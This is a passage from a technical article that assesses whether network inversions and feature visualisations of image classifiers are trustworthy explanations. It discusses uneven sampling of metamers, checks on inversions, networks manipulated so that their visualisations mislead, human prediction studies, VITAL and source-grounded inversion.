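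Even without a prior, the search method influences which image comes out. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly. Running it in several different ways changed how the metamers looked, but people still recognised them poorly. The unrecognisable images are valid metamers even if the sampling is uneven, because each one matches its source in the network. But uneven sampling could affect a ranking of networks if the search finds unrecognisable images more easily in one network than in another.

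## Can an inversion be trusted as an explanation?

A reader might take an inversion as evidence for any of four claims:

- The layer doesn't distinguish the reconstruction from its source.
- The picture shows what the layer encodes.
- The picture shows what the network used to choose its label.
- The picture shows how the network treats ordinary photographs.

A good match supports the claim that the layer doesn't distinguish the images, to within the measured error. The other claims need more evidence. Suppose, for example, that three numbers describe an image: the amount of striping *s*, the amount of grass *g*, and a speckle *n* that is always zero in photographs. One unit in a layer computes *s* + *n* and another computes *g*, and the network labels the image "zebra" whenever *s* + *n* is above 5. A photograph of a zebra with *s* = 8, *g* = 3 and *n* = 0 gives the activations 8 and 3.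 A search might return an image with *s* = 1, *g* = 3 and *n* = 7, which gives the same activations.

The layer responds identically to these two images. In photographs, it measures stripes exactly, but the reconstruction has hardly any, so someone who took it for the contents of the layer would wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't respond to stripes. The reconstruction also has the right amount of grass, although the label doesn't depend on grass. The layer responds to the speckle as it does to stripes, but photographs never contain the speckle, so this confusion never arises in practice.

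More reconstructions would help show what the layer encodes. In the example, they would all have *g* = 3, while *s* and *n* would vary but always add up to 8. A detail that appears in only one reconstruction may come from the starting noise or the prior. "Encodes" can also have two meanings, which *Readout Representation* contrasts. Activations can represent whatever input produced them, or whatever a chosen procedure can recover from them. If someone sees a rope and reports a snake, their brain activity represents a rope in the first sense and a snake in the second. In the second sense, what a layer encodes depends on the procedure. A search recovers scrambled parts from AlexNet's fc8, while a trained decoder recovers colours and rough positions from the same 1,000 numbers.

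To find out what the network used for its label, we have to change the layer's activations and see whether the label scores change. ViT-B/32, for example, divides an image into 49 patches, and Shu made a picture from the activations of each patch at several depths. At the last of these depths, setting any patch's activations to zero had no effect on the network's decision, because the final classifier reads only a separate summary token. The pictures from that depth therefore show information that the layer holds but the label doesn't depend on.

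Claims about ordinary photographs need measurements on photographs, such as the test of pose suggested earlier.

### Six checks

Researchers have several ways to test an inversion, and each catches a different failure:

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Run the picture through the network again and compare its distance from the source with the distances between random pairs of images | a search that never reached a real match |
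| Compare the labels of the picture and the source | a small mismatch that later layers magnify |
| Repeat the search from many starting points | details left over from the starting noise, and searches that got stuck |
| Invert the same network with random weights | effects of the network's design or the search that look like effects of training |
| Show the picture to other networks | invariances peculiar to one network |
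| Change the features inside the network | information that the layer holds but the label doesn't depend on |

Random pairs of images provide a baseline, which is needed because a similarity score can be high for any two images. Suppose a layer has four activations, and the first two are close to 10 for every photograph. Two unrelated photographs might give (10, 10, 1, 0) and (10, 10, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.995. A reconstruction with the same score would be no closer to its source than an unrelated photograph.

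Self-supervised networks do not produce labels to compare, so Feather and colleagues extended this check to them by training a simple linear classifier on top of each one.

Shu points out that some methods for highlighting an image's important pixels give similar results even after researchers randomise the network's weights, so a sharp picture can depend little on what the network has learned. For inversions, however, random weights gave more faithful pictures than trained ones, so the repeated parts appear to come from training.

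### Why a search may miss most of the matching images

Searches from many starting points can all end at the same image and still miss others that match. For example, suppose a layer computes (*x* − 1)(*x* − 10) from a single input *x*. If the source is *x* = 10, the target activation is 0, which *x* = 1 also produces. A search that reduces the error in small steps ends at 1 from any start below 5.5 and at 10 from any start above it. If the starts follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, only about 3 in 1,000 are above 5.5, so 24 searches have a 93% chance of all ending at 1, each with zero error. The experimenter would then know that *x* = 10 also matches only because it is the source.

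The same thing can happen in a real network because every run uses the same kind of starting noise and the same step sizes and penalties, which can steer all the runs towards one part of the pre-image. Mahendran and Vedaldi's test with 24 starts compared only how well the searches matched, so it couldn't have revealed this.

The problem is well known in physics and statistics, where researchers use similar searches to generate random samples with given measurements. Ideally, every sample that fits the measurements would be equally likely. *Multiscale Sparse Microcanonical Models* (2018) notes that starting from noise and reducing the mismatch step by step does not generally achieve this, even when all the samples end up fitting. Methods that take random steps through the set of fitting samples can achieve it, but they need a great deal of computation for large images. *Scattering Spectra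 Models for Physics* (2023) uses the mismatch-reducing method, with 200 steps per sample, and also warns that it makes fitting samples equally likely only under certain conditions.

Häggbom, Karlsmark and Andén (2024), in *Mean-Field Microcanonical Gradient Descent*, showed that the downhill search often loses more variety than matching the target requires. They preserved more of it by moving several loosely linked samples at once. Their tests used financial time series, so they don't measure how much variety a search loses in an image network.

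The downhill method preserves some symmetries. If shifting an image with wrap-around leaves the measurements unchanged and the search starts from white noise, a given pattern is equally likely to appear anywhere in the result. This doesn't apply to AlexNet's fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position.

Uneven sampling weakens claims about what most matching images look like, though any particular match still holds. Starting the search from photographs of other objects, or rewarding it for moving away from the source, can reach parts of the pre-image that searches from noise miss, but neither method samples the pre-image evenly.

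### Pictures that mislead about photographs

Much of the evidence on reliability comes from studies of activation maximisation, a search for the picture that most strongly activates one unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which these pictures are unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs.

They began with Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and took two of its output units, one for feathers (*F*) and one for doughnuts (*D*). They then trained a small classifier, *E*, that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during a search. The new unit works like this formula, in which *k* is a very large number:

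*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*)).

For a photograph, *E* is 1, the doughnut term is zero and *A* equals *F*. For a synthetic image, *E* is 0 and *A* equals *D*. A search for the picture that most activates *A* therefore produces a doughnut, although on photographs the unit responds only to feathers. Geirhos and colleagues applied this circuit to every output unit and could make the resulting pictures show whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

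The same circuit would probably make an inversion misleading too. The target would be the unit's response to feathers in the source photograph. But during the search the unit would respond to doughnuts, so the search would add doughnut features until the unit reached the target. The layer would then respond alike to the photograph and the reconstruction, but it would be wrong to conclude that it responds alike to feathers and doughnuts in photographs.

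Another of their tricks is less likely to work on inversions. They added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero for all the training photographs and become active only when other activations are unusually strong. Activation maximisation then produced nearly identical pictures for all 512 units in one layer, although the network's accuracy didn't change. The trick works because activation maximisation pushes units far beyond their normal range. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which uses a model that predicts brain activity, an optimised picture activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. An inversion is optimised to match activations that a real photograph produced, so units at the matched layer don't need to be pushed that far.

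Geirhos and colleagues present these manipulations mainly as a proof of concept. They also tested an unaltered Inception-V1 by comparing each layer's responses to photographs of a class and to the picture made for that class. On their scale, 1 is the usual similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the usual similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. So in most layers, the network responds to a picture made for "cat" and a photograph of a cat about as differently as it responds to photographs of a cat and a pizza.

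This problem carries over to inversion, because the reconstruction's activations match the source's only from the chosen layer onwards. An inversion from fc6 can produce the fox's activations at that layer through earlier activations that no photograph of a fox would cause. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always using visualisations together with real photographs, and using them to suggest ideas, not to confirm them.

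They also proved a limit on what we can conclude from activation maximisation. Suppose we know which images give a unit's lowest and highest responses, and what those responses are. If we guess the value halfway between them for every other image, we are never wrong by more than half the difference. For neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error.

A function's minimum and maximum aren't enough to predict its values elsewhere. For inputs between 0 and 1, *x*¹⁰⁰ and 1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰ both have a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1, but at *x* = 0.5 the first is almost 0 and the second is almost 1. Knowing that a function always rises doesn't help either, because both of these do. Among the cases that Geirhos and colleagues considered, such predictions were fully reliable only for constant functions and for straight lines in a single input.

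This is a worst-case result, and trained units may be far more regular than these functions. The theorem doesn't cover inversion, but inversion has a similar limitation. It shows only that one more image gives the same response as the source, and a third image could still give almost any response.

### Do such pictures help people predict a network?

If a picture explains what a unit responds to, it should help people predict the unit's response to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with single feature maps from Inception-V1. Ten people saw reference images that activated a map strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

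People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs as references, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster on average. In a second experiment, experts did not do significantly better or worse than other people. The synthetic images are therefore informative, but the photographs that activate a unit most work better. The task was fairly easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the map's responses.

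Supporters of synthetic pictures argue that they isolate the cause of a unit's response. Photographs of dogs usually contain both eyes and a whole face, so they don't show which of the two the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two versions of a photograph that activated a unit strongly, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a different place, and asked people which version activated the unit more. Online participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic pictures for reference and 60% with no reference images. Photographs and other kinds of reference image helped about as much, at 66 to 67%, even though the task was designed around the supposed strength of synthetic pictures.

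*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that people can sometimes solve tasks like the one with the 82% and 92% results by elimination. If the weakly activating references show corn, for example, they can reject a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. The paper's control experiment replaces the strongly activating references with images that carry almost no information. If the task measured only understanding of the feature, people should do no better than chance.

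Elimination can't fully explain the advantage of photographs, though. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones, people still did better with a photograph (73%) than with a synthetic picture (65%).

These percentages don't apply directly to inversion, which matches thousands of activations instead of maximising one, but the comparison with photographs would be just as useful. An experimenter could show people either an inversion or the real photographs whose activations are closest to the source's, then ask them which of two new images the layer would treat as more like the source. If the inversion helped no more than the photographs, it would be a poor guide to how the layer treats ordinary images, though it could still reveal a match that no collection of photographs contains.

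### Making the pictures more typical

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried to avoid unnatural activations. To visualise a class, their method searches for a picture whose activations in several layers resemble those for real photographs of the class, instead of maximising the class score. For each filter, it sorts the activations from the picture and from the photographs, then pulls the picture's largest value towards the photographs' largest, its second largest towards their second largest, and so on. This discourages repetition, because a picture with too many copies of a dog's ear would have too many high values.

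ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 99.9% of these pictures, compared with 29% and 21% for two earlier methods. CLIP, which was not used to make them, recognised 67%, close to its 69% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants asked to describe a picture in their own words came much closer to the right class than they did with the earlier methods.

These pictures are easier to understand, but not necessarily better evidence about the network. Their activations are made to resemble those for dog photographs, so they will tend to contain whatever those photographs have in common, including features that hardly affect the label. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit they are visualising.

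The method would probably do well on Geirhos and colleagues' comparison with photographs, but that would be weak evidence for it, because it optimises nearly what the comparison measures. It still handles complex spatial arrangements poorly. This may be partly because sorting the activations discards their positions, so a jumble of a dog's parts can score almost as well as a whole dog.

### Using the source's own forward pass

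Shu's source-grounded inversion runs the source through the network, records how the network processed it, and uses that record to work backwards from the selected activations to the pixels in a single pass. Backpropagation carries a signal back through each block of layers, and a linear map turns that signal into an estimate of the activations that entered the block. A second map corrects part of the remaining error. For the ImageNet tests, Shu fitted these maps once per network on 4,096 photographs, using a direct formula instead of gradual training. After that, an inversion took about 0.14 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for the search from noise.

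On 1,024 other photographs, the results looked much more like their sources than those from the earlier search. The average cosine similarity between the pixels of the result and the source was 0.938 for ResNet18, 0.931 for ResNet50 and 0.845 for ConvNeXt-B, but lower for two transformers, ViT-B/32 (0.702) and Swin-T (0.504). At four depths of ResNet50, it stayed between 0.928 and 0.945.

The backward pass uses details of the source's forward pass that the selected activations may not contain, such as the positions of the largest values in max pooling, so the reconstructions don't show that the deep layers of ResNet50 retain almost the whole photograph. If a window in the source has the values 4, 9 and 1, backpropagation sends the signal for the 9 to the middle position, because the forward pass recorded the largest value there. If the record came from another image whose window had the values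 2, 3 and 8, the signal for the same 9 would go to the last position. A record of which ReLU units were active restores information in a similar way.

Mahendran and Vedaldi made this point about DeConvNet, an earlier visualisation method that also copies the positions of the pooling maxima from the forward pass instead of inferring them from the activations.

Shu tested the effect directly by combining the selected activations of one image with the forward pass of another. For ResNet18, the resulting picture had a pixel similarity of 0.939 with the image that supplied the forward pass and only 0.034 with the image that supplied the activations. When both came from the same image, the average had been 0.938, so replacing all the selected activations made almost no difference to the picture's similarity to the forward-pass image. The activations had more influence in ViT-B/32, but the picture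 still mainly resembled the image that supplied the forward pass (0.692, against 0.016 for the other).

Resemblance to the source is therefore weak evidence about what the code contains. A code that had lost the photograph's layout could still give a faithful picture, because the forward pass would supply the layout. Shu says that the inverse depends on both the code and the forward pass, and doesn't use resemblance to judge whether an inverse is correct. The activations do matter somewhat. Setting them all to zero gives an empty picture, and selecting different channels of ResNet18 gives pictures with an average similarity of only 0.497 to one another. A better way to study the code is to change it while keeping the forward pass fixed, and see how the picture changes.

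Shu also tested whether the features in some of the pictures affect the network's decisions. Shu ranked the channels of ResNet18, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32 by their estimated contribution to the predicted class's lead, using 16 correctly labelled bird photographs per network. Shu made pictures from the top 1, 4, 8 or 16 channels at four depths and, separately, replaced those channels' activations with their averages over other images. Replacing the top channels reduced the lead more than replacing randomly chosen ones in all 48 combinations of network, depth and group size.

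These interventions are good evidence that the chosen channels affect the decision, which was already likely because Shu had ranked the channels by an estimate of that effect. They don't test the pictures, which Shu never fed back into the networks. Suppose the picture from an influential group of channels shows a striped wing. The stripes could come mostly from the forward pass, while the channels respond to something else in the photograph. To test the explanation the picture suggests, one could remove the stripes from the photograph and measure whether those channels and the lead change.
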